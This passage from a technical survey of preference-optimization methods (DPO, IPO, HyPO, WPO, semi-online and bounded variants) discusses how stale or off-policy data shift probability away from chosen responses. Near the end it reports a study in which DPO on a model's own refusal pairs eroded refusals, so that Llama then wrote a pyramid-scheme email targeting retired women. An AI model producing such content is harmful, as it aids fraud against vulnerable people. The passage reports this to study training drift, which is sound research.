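This is the most informative experiment on the question so far, because coverage in the ordinary sense was identical. The difference was whether each response arrived while the policy was likely to produce it. A rejected response from late in the online run may be very rare under the starting model, so using it in an early update lowers the probability of something the policy hardly ever produces. The same problem occurs when a rejected response from early in the run arrives late, after training has made it rare.

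Another reason, unrelated to rare responses, is that the saved pairs record the mistakes of the policy that generated them. A second policy trained in a different order makes different mistakes, and the data may not contain corrections for them.

A variation on the experiment helps separate the two reasons. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only raises the probability of the better of two responses and does not push the other down. Online training still beat training on the original dataset, except on Chat Arena, but training on the shuffled online data now did about as well as online training. This is what one would expect if stale data harm a policy mainly by lowering the probability of responses it rarely gives. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the comparison covers only the range of KL divergence that this loss reached, and the loss may not have moved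 the policy far enough to make new mistakes.

### Better responses, better classifiers and larger models

Tang and colleagues next tested whether the problem was just the low quality of the fixed responses. They took two responses to each prompt from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, had the golden model label them, and trained a new policy offline on the labeled pairs. The new policy was only slightly better than the starting model, and its responses were far worse than the ones it was trained on.

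Pan and colleagues' finding about the quality of chosen responses came from pairing strong responses with weaker ones. Tang and colleagues took both responses from the same strong policy, and both were unlikely under the model in training, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. To see which feature mattered, Tang and colleagues also paired responses from step 800 of the online run with responses from step 4,000, which differ more in quality. This did not help much either, but pairing the step-800 responses with responses from the starting model did help. Having at least one response in the pair close to the starting policy helped most reliably.

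A trained policy can classify preference pairs by the sign of its margin. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while online policies scored slightly below 50%, no better than guessing. Yet the online policies wrote better responses, and among offline runs accuracy correlated little with win rate. Offline training improves the margin on a fixed set of pairs, which is what its loss measures, but that margin is only loosely related to what the policy generates.

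The proxy judges were better classifiers than policies of the same size, with training accuracy of about 70% to 90%. Their accuracy on responses from the online run fell as the policy moved away from the judges' training data. This partly explains why online policies also got worse after a certain point.

Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. As size increased, the results from shuffled online data came closer to those from online training on two of three datasets. The gap between online training and the original fixed data also narrowed, but more slowly. Tang and colleagues had to reduce the batch size and number of steps for the larger models, and 11 billion parameters is small by later standards, so the trend is weak evidence about current models.

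They took one measurement of log-probability, which showed that the chosen responses in the original dataset became less likely than under the starting model in the online, offline and shuffled runs. The fall was steepest offline. A fall alone is unsurprising given the forward-KL argument, because the starting model had been finetuned on both responses in each pair. The steeper offline fall is consistent with more drift, but the plots do not compare the runs at equal divergence or show which responses became more likely.

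### When the best responses are far away

Tajwar and colleagues designed tasks that differ in how far the best responses lie from what the reference policy usually produces. In the simplest task, a prompt is a single token, a response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the exact reward is known. This task has two reward functions, one that peaks at responses the reference policy rarely gives and one that peaks near the policy's most likely responses.

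The training method was supervised learning on the best of several samples. Generating a larger batch at a time and working through it in small updates made the data staler, because the policy had changed more by the time it was trained on the last responses. With both reward functions, fresher data led to faster learning and higher reward, but the difference was much smaller when the best responses were already likely.

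The same pattern appeared in language models trained to write responses of a certain length. A reward model trained on preference pairs scored the responses.

- When shorter was better, PPO learned faster with a batch of 64 responses than with 256. Each update used 64 responses, so at the larger size the policy took four updates before sampling again.
- When the target was the average length in the dataset, 203 tokens, the batch size made almost no difference.
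- In a third task shorter was again better, but 95% of the preference data consisted of responses cut to a random, usually short, length. The data now looked unlike the reference policy's output, and the advantage of fresh samples grew.

A reward model can easily learn length, so its scores probably stayed reliable even for responses far from its training data. Real preferences are harder to learn, so Tajwar and colleagues repeated the test with Pythia-1.4B, a small model, on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. Fresher samples again led to higher reward, both for REINFORCE and for a supervised method that weights samples by reward.

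These runs all sampled from the policy and varied only the delay. DPO and IPO were also compared directly on fixed pairs (offline) and fresh pairs (online). Online IPO learned faster than offline IPO and reached a higher reward with both reward functions in the ten-token task. Online DPO beat both offline DPO and PPO in the two tasks that rewarded short responses. When the target was the average length, all the methods performed about equally well.

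Reusing each sample for several updates had mixed effects. PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to PPO's limit on responses whose probability has changed too much. Supervised training on the best samples, which has no such limit, improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many more.

These results all concern reward or length, so they do not show that drift caused the offline runs to do worse. A policy that moved too slowly would also score badly.

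### Chosen responses in offline runs

Tajwar and colleagues did track log-probabilities, but only in offline training. In their ten-token task, both responses in each pair came from the reference policy. With few prompts, IPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With many prompts, the chosen responses could lose probability too, and the probability the pairs lost went to responses outside the data. This is direct evidence that probability can move outside the pairs even when the initial policy generated them, so sampling once from that policy is evidently not enough to prevent drift.

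In full-sized experiments, the direction in which DPO moved log-probabilities varied. When Pythia-1.4B trained on AlpacaFarm, the log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell. When Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models, the log-probability of chosen responses rose and that of rejected ones fell. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's pairs differ more in meaning, since an answer by GPT-4 may be paired with one by GPT-3.5, and that the larger model had enough capacity to separate them.

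The Baichuan2 experiments show a similar contrast. The probability of chosen responses fell when the model family wrote both responses in a pair and rose when another source wrote at least one. Two samples from one model tend to resemble each other, which strengthens the coupling between them, and a sample that is already likely under the model has less room to rise. The contrast therefore doesn't show that responses from other sources protect against drift. The Pythia and Mistral runs also differ in model, dataset and size, so they cannot isolate the effect of who wrote the responses.

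### A comparison from 2025

More recently, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) introduced QRPO in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* and compared it with DPO and two related methods, REBEL and SimPO, while systematically varying the source of the data. They trained 225 models with each method. The chat experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

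Each method could learn from a dataset's responses or from responses the starting model had written to the same prompts. Matrenok and colleagues call the second kind "off-policy", but it is initial-policy data. They did not sample new responses during training in any run, and they list the effect of online data as an open question.

Whether fixed or fresh responses worked better depended on the quality of the fixed ones. Magpie-Air contains responses from a Llama model stronger than either starting model, and most methods did best on it with the dataset's own responses. UltraFeedback's responses were worse than those the starting models could write, and most methods did best there after replacing them. Supervised finetuning on the chosen responses roughly indicates the difference in quality. It raised the Llama starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.1% to 23.0%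 with Magpie-Air, but lowered it to 9.8% with UltraFeedback.

These are quality measurements, and they are better controlled than the Baichuan2 comparison because the same reward model labelled the data from both sources and each method had the same tuning budget. But changing the source still changes both how good the responses are and how likely the model is to give them. With Magpie-Air, stronger responses seem to have outweighed the disadvantage of being unfamiliar to the model. So when the model's own responses give better results in an experiment, the reason may be that the alternative responses were weak.

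The better choice of responses also depended on the penalty $\beta$. When QRPO trained the Llama model on Magpie-Air prompts with $\beta = 0.1$, the model's own responses led to higher reward than the dataset's if the method had enough samples to estimate its training targets. With $\beta = 0.003$, the dataset's responses gave the best result overall.

The QRPO loss suggests why. It works with single responses and replaces each reward by a quantile $q$, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Training then pulls each response towards a fixed log-ratio:

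$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\to\; q - \beta\log\big[\beta(e^{1/\beta}-1)\big].$$

The subtracted term is a threshold. Training raises the probability of responses above it and lowers that of responses below it. The threshold is about 0.77 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.98 for $\beta = 0.003$. Quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so training with the smaller $\beta$ lowers the probability of about 98% of them. Even the best of six samples falls below the threshold nine times in ten. At low $\beta$, initial-policy data therefore contain very few examples of what the policy should say. Responses from a stronger model are more often above the threshold.

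Matrenok and colleagues argue that fixed targets also counteract drift, because the loss no longer allows both responses in a pair to lose probability together. They tracked one run on a fixed preference dataset with $\beta = 0.1$. The chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, which correspond to target log-ratios of about +1.4 and −3.2. The chosen responses first lost some probability and then rose above their starting level, while the rejected ones fell, as the targets require. This is evidence that training on a fixed dataset need not make chosen responses less likely if the loss specifies how likely they should be. It does not show which unseen responses gained or lost probability, since the targets apply only to responses in the data.

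## How much fresh sampling is needed, and what can stand in for it?

Fully online training is slow because the policy has to write new responses at every step and a judge has to score them. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) timed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as GRPO on a fixed dataset.

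Developers can save time by scoring fewer responses, sampling new ones less often, or making better use of old pairs. The table starts with the options that follow the current policy most closely.

| Approach | When the responses match the current policy | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Online training | At every step | Yes |
| HyPO | At every step, for the KL penalty only | No |
| Semi-online DPO | Just after each refresh | Yes |
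| Reweighting old pairs | At most at the start | No |
| Changing the loss | At most at the start | No |

### Fresh samples without labels

HyPO, the method of Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples to DPO. It repeats four operations:

1. Take a batch of old preference pairs and compute the DPO loss on them.
2. Let the current policy write new responses to prompts from the dataset.
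3. Compute each new response's log-ratio of policy to reference policy.
4. Update the policy to lower the DPO loss and the KL divergence together.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The method is derived from the problem of finding the lowest DPO loss among policies whose divergence from the reference policy stays within the limit that a bounded reward guarantees for RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model to supply that limit, so developers have to tune the penalty weight $\lambda$ instead. The update pushes against each newly sampled response in proportion to its log-ratio, which is treated as a constant.

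Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. They trained two Pythia models for one pass over the preference pairs, with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Reverse KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
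| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

These divergences are large for such short texts. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 44.9 nats is at least 0.85 nats per token. In a full-length summary, the smaller DPO model typically gave each token it wrote 2.3 times the probability that the reference policy did. With HyPO, the factor was about 1.7.

The method penalises the divergence, so the lower divergence is unsurprising. The rise in win rate is more informative, because it suggests that some of the movement under plain DPO was useless or harmful. But Tang and colleagues found that win rates often rise and then fall as a policy moves away from its starting point, so stopping DPO earlier might have produced part of the same gain. A comparison at equal divergence would help settle this.

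When Song and colleagues extended training to five passes, HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference policy than DPO did. In a chat experiment, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of ten, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

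HyPO's penalty restrains the model on unseen responses, which the DPO loss does not do. But HyPO still trains on stale pairs. Its DPO loss keeps pushing down old rejected responses however rare they become, and the penalty has to counteract the squeezing that follows. The penalty also does not distinguish good new responses from bad ones. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate on summaries remains below PPO's, although HyPO needs neither a reward model nor the extra network that PPO uses to predict rewards.

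### Samples refreshed at intervals

Iterative DPO trains on a whole dataset, generates new responses with the resulting model, and repeats. Semi-online DPO does the same at shorter intervals, and Lanchantin and colleagues tested how long those intervals can be. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and updated the generating model every $s$ training steps. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For chat, a reward model scored responses to prompts from real users, and the best and worst responses to each prompt formed a pair.

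The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, then length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard, both of which are chat tests. Different models were trained for mathematics and for chat.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
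| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. The chat results are less clear. Refreshing every 10 updates ($s = 10$) gave about 95% of the gain from offline to online training on AlpacaEval 2, but only about 40% on Arena-Hard. Refreshing every 5 updates ($s = 5$) gave most of the gain on both benchmarks.

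Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable with their chat settings. Those runs had only 1,000 prompts, so in 100 updates the same model generated responses for about three passes over them. An interval measured in updates is therefore hard to carry over from one training run to another. How far the policy moves between refreshes probably matters more, and that depends on the learning rate, the loss and the task.

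Between refreshes, the responses behave like data sampled from the initial policy. They start out likely and grow stale, but training discards them before they become very stale. However, if a bad response becomes common, nothing corrects it until the next refresh.

Log-probabilities also provide some evidence. Lanchantin and colleagues added a supervised loss on the chosen responses, a common remedy for displacement, to online and semi-online DPO on mathematics. It didn't help, and their explanation is that the chosen responses' log-probabilities hardly fell in these runs. Probability may still have become more concentrated, since the entropy of the model's next-token predictions fell considerably on the same task.

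When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference policy fixed during online DPO on mathematics, responses tended to collapse in length and the validation reward fell. Updating the reference policy along with the generating model reduced this risk. Kim and colleagues' theory instead supports a fixed reference, because a moving one weakens the pull towards the original model. Both could be right, since a recent reference may stabilize each stretch of training even as the model drifts further from where it started.

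Longer intervals save time because a separate group of processors can answer all the prompts for an interval in parallel, without waiting for each update. They don't reduce the number of responses the policy has to write.

### Why old pairs are hard to reweight

Another approach keeps the old pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy would be likely to produce. Importance sampling is the standard statistical method for this. If the pairs came from the reference policy, the correct weight is

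$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Each old pair is weighted by how likely the current policy is to produce it relative to the reference policy, so a pair that is now twice as likely counts double. As long as the reference policy can produce everything the current policy can, the weighted DPO loss on old pairs equals, on average, the unweighted loss on fresh ones.

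This holds only on average. Each ratio is a product of one ratio per token, so over hundreds of tokens it varies enormously even if each token ratio is close to one. Suppose both responses have 200 tokens, and the token ratios vary independently around one with a standard deviation of 0.1. A few pairs then receive most of the total weight, and 10,000 weighted pairs are equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a million weighted pairs are equivalent to fewer than one. A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 1 nat per response, while the summarisation models above moved by 27 to 69 nats.

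Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, reduce the variance by capping the weight. Their motivation is a flaw in DPO's built-in penalty, which appears if we expand the loss for small margins:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m)\approx\log 2-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta m+\tfrac{1}{8}\beta^2m^2.$$

The squared term discourages large margins. On fresh samples, its average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a reverse KL penalty, but on samples from the reference policy it generally doesn't.

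On old data, the squared term pushes down responses whose log-ratio is above the average for the old samples and pushes up those below it. If every response in the data has lost probability by the same factor, the term has no effect. It therefore doesn't restore lost probability, but it doesn't by itself drive probability out of the data either. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it pushes both responses down and so promotes responses outside the data. One part of its gradient does this, in proportion to the forward KL divergence, but the other part offsets it.

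The cap limits large weights but not small ones. In an ablation, Nguyen and colleagues got the best win rate with a maximum weight of $e$, or about 2.7, so a pair that should have a weight of 50 gets less than 3. If the chosen response has lost 5 nats and the rejected one 15, the weight is $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion, and the pair is effectively removed from the dataset.

Weighting pairs by how much their probability has changed from the reference policy addresses one cause of squeezing directly, because training stops pushing down responses that it has already made rare. But it also stops raising the chosen response in the same pair, so that response doesn't recover. The weights provide no information about unseen responses. Every pair also starts with a weight of 1, including pairs from other models that the reference policy would almost never have written.

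Nguyen and colleagues also compare the effect to early stopping, because the average ratio fell during training and fewer pairs contributed to the updates. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to summarise, using a separate reward model in place of human judgment. With a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse. The weighted version settled at a divergence of about 30 nats and did not get worse. At that divergence, the weights can hardly give an accurate estimate of the loss on fresh samples, so early stopping is the more convincing explanation.

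On Anthropic-HH, the weighted model's responses won 74.0% of GPT-4-judged comparisons against the dataset's chosen responses, while plain DPO's won 71.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, the weighted model scored 6.3% and plain DPO scored 5.8%.

### Gentler weights and moving references

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, give up exact correction for stability. WPO multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by a weight for each response, based on the geometric mean of its token probabilities under the current policy:

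$$w(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)^{1/T}.$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9 in one 200-token response and 0.5 in another, the responses' full probabilities differ by a factor of about $10^{51}$, but their WPO weights differ by a factor of only 1.8. Zhou and colleagues also adjust each token's probability for how uncertain the model is at that point, so that the model's own responses all receive roughly equal weight.

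WPO reduces the weight of an unlikely pair from the first step, which the ratio to the reference policy cannot do. But the weight changes slowly afterwards. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run with Pythia-410M, rejected responses lost 26 nats on average. For a 100-token response, that loss would reduce the WPO weight by only 23%. WPO therefore corrects mainly for where the responses came from, and much less for how training has changed the model since.

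On UltraFeedback, WPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 24.4%, from 20.6% with DPO, averaged over five runs. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the five-run average rose from 28.2% to 33.8%. When Zhou and colleagues weighted pairs by the rejected response alone, they got nearly the full benefit, but weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This fits the squeezing account, though win rates don't measure where the probability went.

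The improvement in chat came with lower mathematics scores. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the Llama model scored 74.7% after DPO and 72.0% after WPO. When the training data also included the model's own responses, it scored 75.1% after DPO and 66.7% after WPO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't close the gap between off-policy and on-policy training.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh claim more for their method. They derive it from prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, but it amounts to two changes that one can understand without the theory:

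- Every $k$ steps, the reference policy becomes a copy of the policy from just before the latest update.
- Before computing the loss, the method limits each token's ratio of policy to reference policy to a range, typically from 0.22 to 4.48. A token outside the range contributes nothing to the update.

Liu and colleagues applied these changes to DPO, GRPO and a third loss, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on fixed responses from other models. With the ordinary losses, online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training. With the modified losses, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it was also more than six times as fast. Moving the reference policy accounted for most of the improvement, but closing the gap completely also required the limit on token ratios.

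The result was significantly worse when Liu and colleagues trained only on the quarter of responses that were least likely under the starting model. In that quarter, the typical token probability ranged from 0.36 to 0.70. The method therefore seems to be a better substitute for continued sampling than for a sensible choice of initial responses.

They also tested longer intervals on mathematics, with GRPO and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model generated 64 times as many responses at once, then trained on them for 64 steps. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse this way than with fresh samples at every step. The modified version matched the 59.3% accuracy of online training, provided the reference policy wasn't updated too often. Updating it every 12 to 24 steps worked, but updating it at every step made training collapse. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no loss from a 100-step interval with ordinary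 DPO, which also suggests that the tolerable interval depends on the loss function and its settings.

The method's effect on drift is less clear. If the reference policy changes at every step, the ratios measure only the change since the previous update, so the limit restrains sudden jumps but not the total distance from the original model. The DPO margin also returns almost to zero each time the reference changes. A pair therefore keeps nearly its full weight however well the model already separates it, which should worsen squeezing on fixed data. The win rates suggest that any such harm was small or that something else outweighed it. Measuring the log-probabilities of unseen responses would distinguish between these explanations.

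### Remedies in the loss

The remaining methods use neither new responses nor new weights based on sampling theory. They change what the loss rewards on the old pairs.

**An added supervised term** directly raises the log-probability of the chosen response. Cho and colleagues note that its strength is hard to set. At the start of training, with common values ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the supervised term), it pushes the chosen response up 20 times as hard as DPO does. DPO's push then weakens as the margin grows, while the weight on the supervised term stays fixed. A strong enough term prevents displacement, but training can then turn into imitation of the chosen responses. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on Anthropic-HH, DPO with such a term won 66.5% of GPT-4's judgments, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO.

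**DPO-Positive** adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy, so it also targets displacement but not other drift. In the earlier example, the chosen response rose from 0.30 to 0.40, the rejected response fell from 0.20 to 0.04, and responses outside the pair rose from 0.50 to 0.56. This policy incurs no penalty, even though responses outside the pair gained probability. Cho and colleagues saw the same pattern in a toy task with four responses to each prompt. DPO-Positive kept the chosen response's probability from falling but barely raised it for one prompt, and some unseen responses still gained probability.

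**Bounded DPO** is Cho and colleagues' own proposal. It replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained policy and the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

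The denominator never falls below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, however rare the rejected response becomes. Lowering that response's probability can therefore reduce the loss only by a limited amount, and any further reduction has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response. The table shows this for the running example with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Chosen | Rejected | All others | DPO loss | Bounded loss |
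|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before training) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.603 | 0.684 |
| 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.603 | 0.654 |
| 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.603 | 0.633 |

DPO assigns the same loss to all three trained policies. The bounded loss is lowest for the policy that behaves as intended, but it also decreases for the two that drift, so it discourages drift but does not rule it out.

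The same bound guarantees that if the loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen response's probability stays at or above $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that probability can fall by at most half. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee then no longer holds for those pairs.

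The bounded loss's downward push on rejected responses also weakens far sooner than DPO's. Once a rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats, its share of the mixture is below 1%, and the push against it shrinks accordingly. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's gradient weight is still about a quarter of its starting value at a margin of 20 nats.

In the 100-epoch run described earlier, the pair's summed probability stayed high under the bounded loss but declined under DPO, and the model trained with the bounded loss stayed close to the reference policy. This is direct evidence that less probability moved out of the pairs, though it comes from one run with a very small model. The evidence that the bounded loss improves quality is weaker. On IFEval, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 74.3 with the bounded loss and 72.7 with DPO. The test has 541 prompts and each method had one run,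 so the 1.6-point difference could easily be chance.

**Gradient-Gated DPO** reduces the downward push on a rejected response when the policy already finds that response unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi multiply its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate

$$g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the gate closes. With their values of $\tau = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 50$, the gate is 0.99 at a typical token probability of 0.20, 0.50 at 0.10 and 0.08 at 0.05. Closing the gate also makes the margin in the loss smaller, so the upward push on the chosen response fades more slowly.

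The table compares changes in log-probability after training Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The last column covers the probe texts unrelated to the preference pair. Cal-DPO is a variant of DPO that pulls the implied reward towards a fixed target.

| Method | Margin | Chosen response | Unrelated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after finetuning on both responses | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
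| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO and the gated method ended at the same margin, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with plain DPO, which reached a much larger one. The chosen response lost a little probability under IPO but gained a little under the gated method, and the probability of unrelated texts fell much less with the gate. Cal-DPO came close to the gated result without a gate, which suggests that a fixed target can achieve much of the same effect.

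Like the WPO weight, the gate depends mainly on how rare a response was at the start of training. If a 100-token response starts with a typical token probability of 0.20 and loses 26 nats of log-probability, its typical token probability falls only to 0.15 and the gate stays above 0.9. The threshold therefore has to suit the model and the data. Mouiche and Bahi used a threshold of 0.03 in one run that combined the gate with finetuning on both responses. The gate hardly closed, and the chosen responses lost 5.42 nats.

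**Finetuning on both responses** before DPO, a remedy that Ren and Sutherland tested, didn't stop the chosen responses from losing log-probability in Mouiche and Bahi's experiment. They lost slightly more than under plain DPO, and their margin over the rejected responses was much smaller. However, each loss is measured from the model just before DPO, and the additional finetuning may have made the chosen responses more likely at that point, so they could have lost more and still ended up more likely. Ren and Sutherland got more favourable results with a different model. Given these mixed results, this remedy looks less dependable than the gate or the bounded loss.

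All of these losses can limit how far training pushes down a rejected response or keep the chosen one from losing probability. If an unseen bad response gains probability anyway, the old pairs contain no evidence of it. Of the options that avoid new labels, only HyPO samples such a response and uses it in training.

### What released models have used

Developers have released models trained at several points in this range. Hugging Face trained its chat model Zephyr (2023) with DPO on other models' responses. Zhou and colleagues started from the same finetuned model as Zephyr and used the same settings. Plain DPO on UltraFeedback raised their model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 9.5% to 20.6%. Replacing the UltraFeedback responses with the model's own gave slightly worse results, which they attribute to the low quality of the starting model's responses. Mixing the model's own responses with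 GPT-4 Turbo's gave the best results.

Cho and colleagues cite NVIDIA's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B (2024), among other works, for adding a supervised term to DPO. For reasoning models, Lanchantin and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1 (2025), whose developers used GRPO at large scale on problems with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. The asynchronous INTELLECT-3 system described earlier is close to fully online.

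## When does on-policy sampling fail to prevent drift?

A model can drift even when it wrote every response in its training data. Razin and colleagues found this when they trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test set.

### Training on pairs of refusals

Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each one a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a small reward model called PairRM ranked the two. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals.

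After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. When asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused both times before training but wrote the email afterwards.

The refusal rate is evidence about drift as well as quality because it estimates the combined probability of all refusals, however they are worded. In Llama, about 41% of the total probability moved from refusals to other responses. This figure is approximate because the test sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likelier tokens. For most prompts, neither response in the preference pair complied with the request, so those pairs did not contain the behaviour that gained probability.

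The result resembles that of the single-token experiment, in which training on "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. Refusal rates also dropped when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals. Breaking ties at random instead of with PairRM gave similar results, so PairRM's judgments probably did not cause the drop.

They tested three alternatives. The table gives the average change in the log-probability of chosen responses.

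| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the model's own pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| The same, with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on own pairs with low CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| DPO on other models' responses | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The CHES filter, which removes pairs whose responses have similar hidden states, kept only 5% of the data, or about 18 pairs. It tended to remove pairs whose two responses were of the same kind. Training on so few pairs might explain why refusals didn't fall, but not why they rose. The chosen responses still lost probability after filtering, so that probability must have gone largely to other refusals. In Gemma, the chosen responses lost over three quarters as much probability as they did without the filter, even though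 the refusal rate rose instead of falling.

The pairs of other models' responses always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, and the learning rate used for them was a fifth as high. Because of these differences, the comparison doesn't show that off-policy data are safer. The contrast within each pair is a more likely explanation for the result.

Razin and colleagues sampled the pairs once and never refreshed them, so their experiment shows that data sampled from the initial policy can cause severe drift, but it does not test continual sampling. With fresh samples, harmful answers would have started to appear in the pairs as those answers became more likely, and the judge would have ranked them below refusals. Refreshes would have had to come early, though, because one pass over about 370 pairs in batches of 32 takes only a dozen updates. Semi-online DPO with a refresh every 100 updates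 would not have replaced any pairs.

### When a model's own responses are weak

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models for two rounds of DPO. In each round, the responses came from either UltraFeedback or the model as it stood at the start of that round, and PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Zephyr" here is the finetuned model from which the released Zephyr was trained.

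| Source of responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
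| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama improved more with its own responses from every starting point. Phi-2, Qwen and Pythia did better with UltraFeedback's. Many of the gaps for these weaker models are under two points on a test of 805 prompts, so any one of them could be chance, but UltraFeedback's responses did better in all nine comparisons. Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback in the first round. If it had trained on UltraFeedback in that round, it gained more from its own responses in the second.

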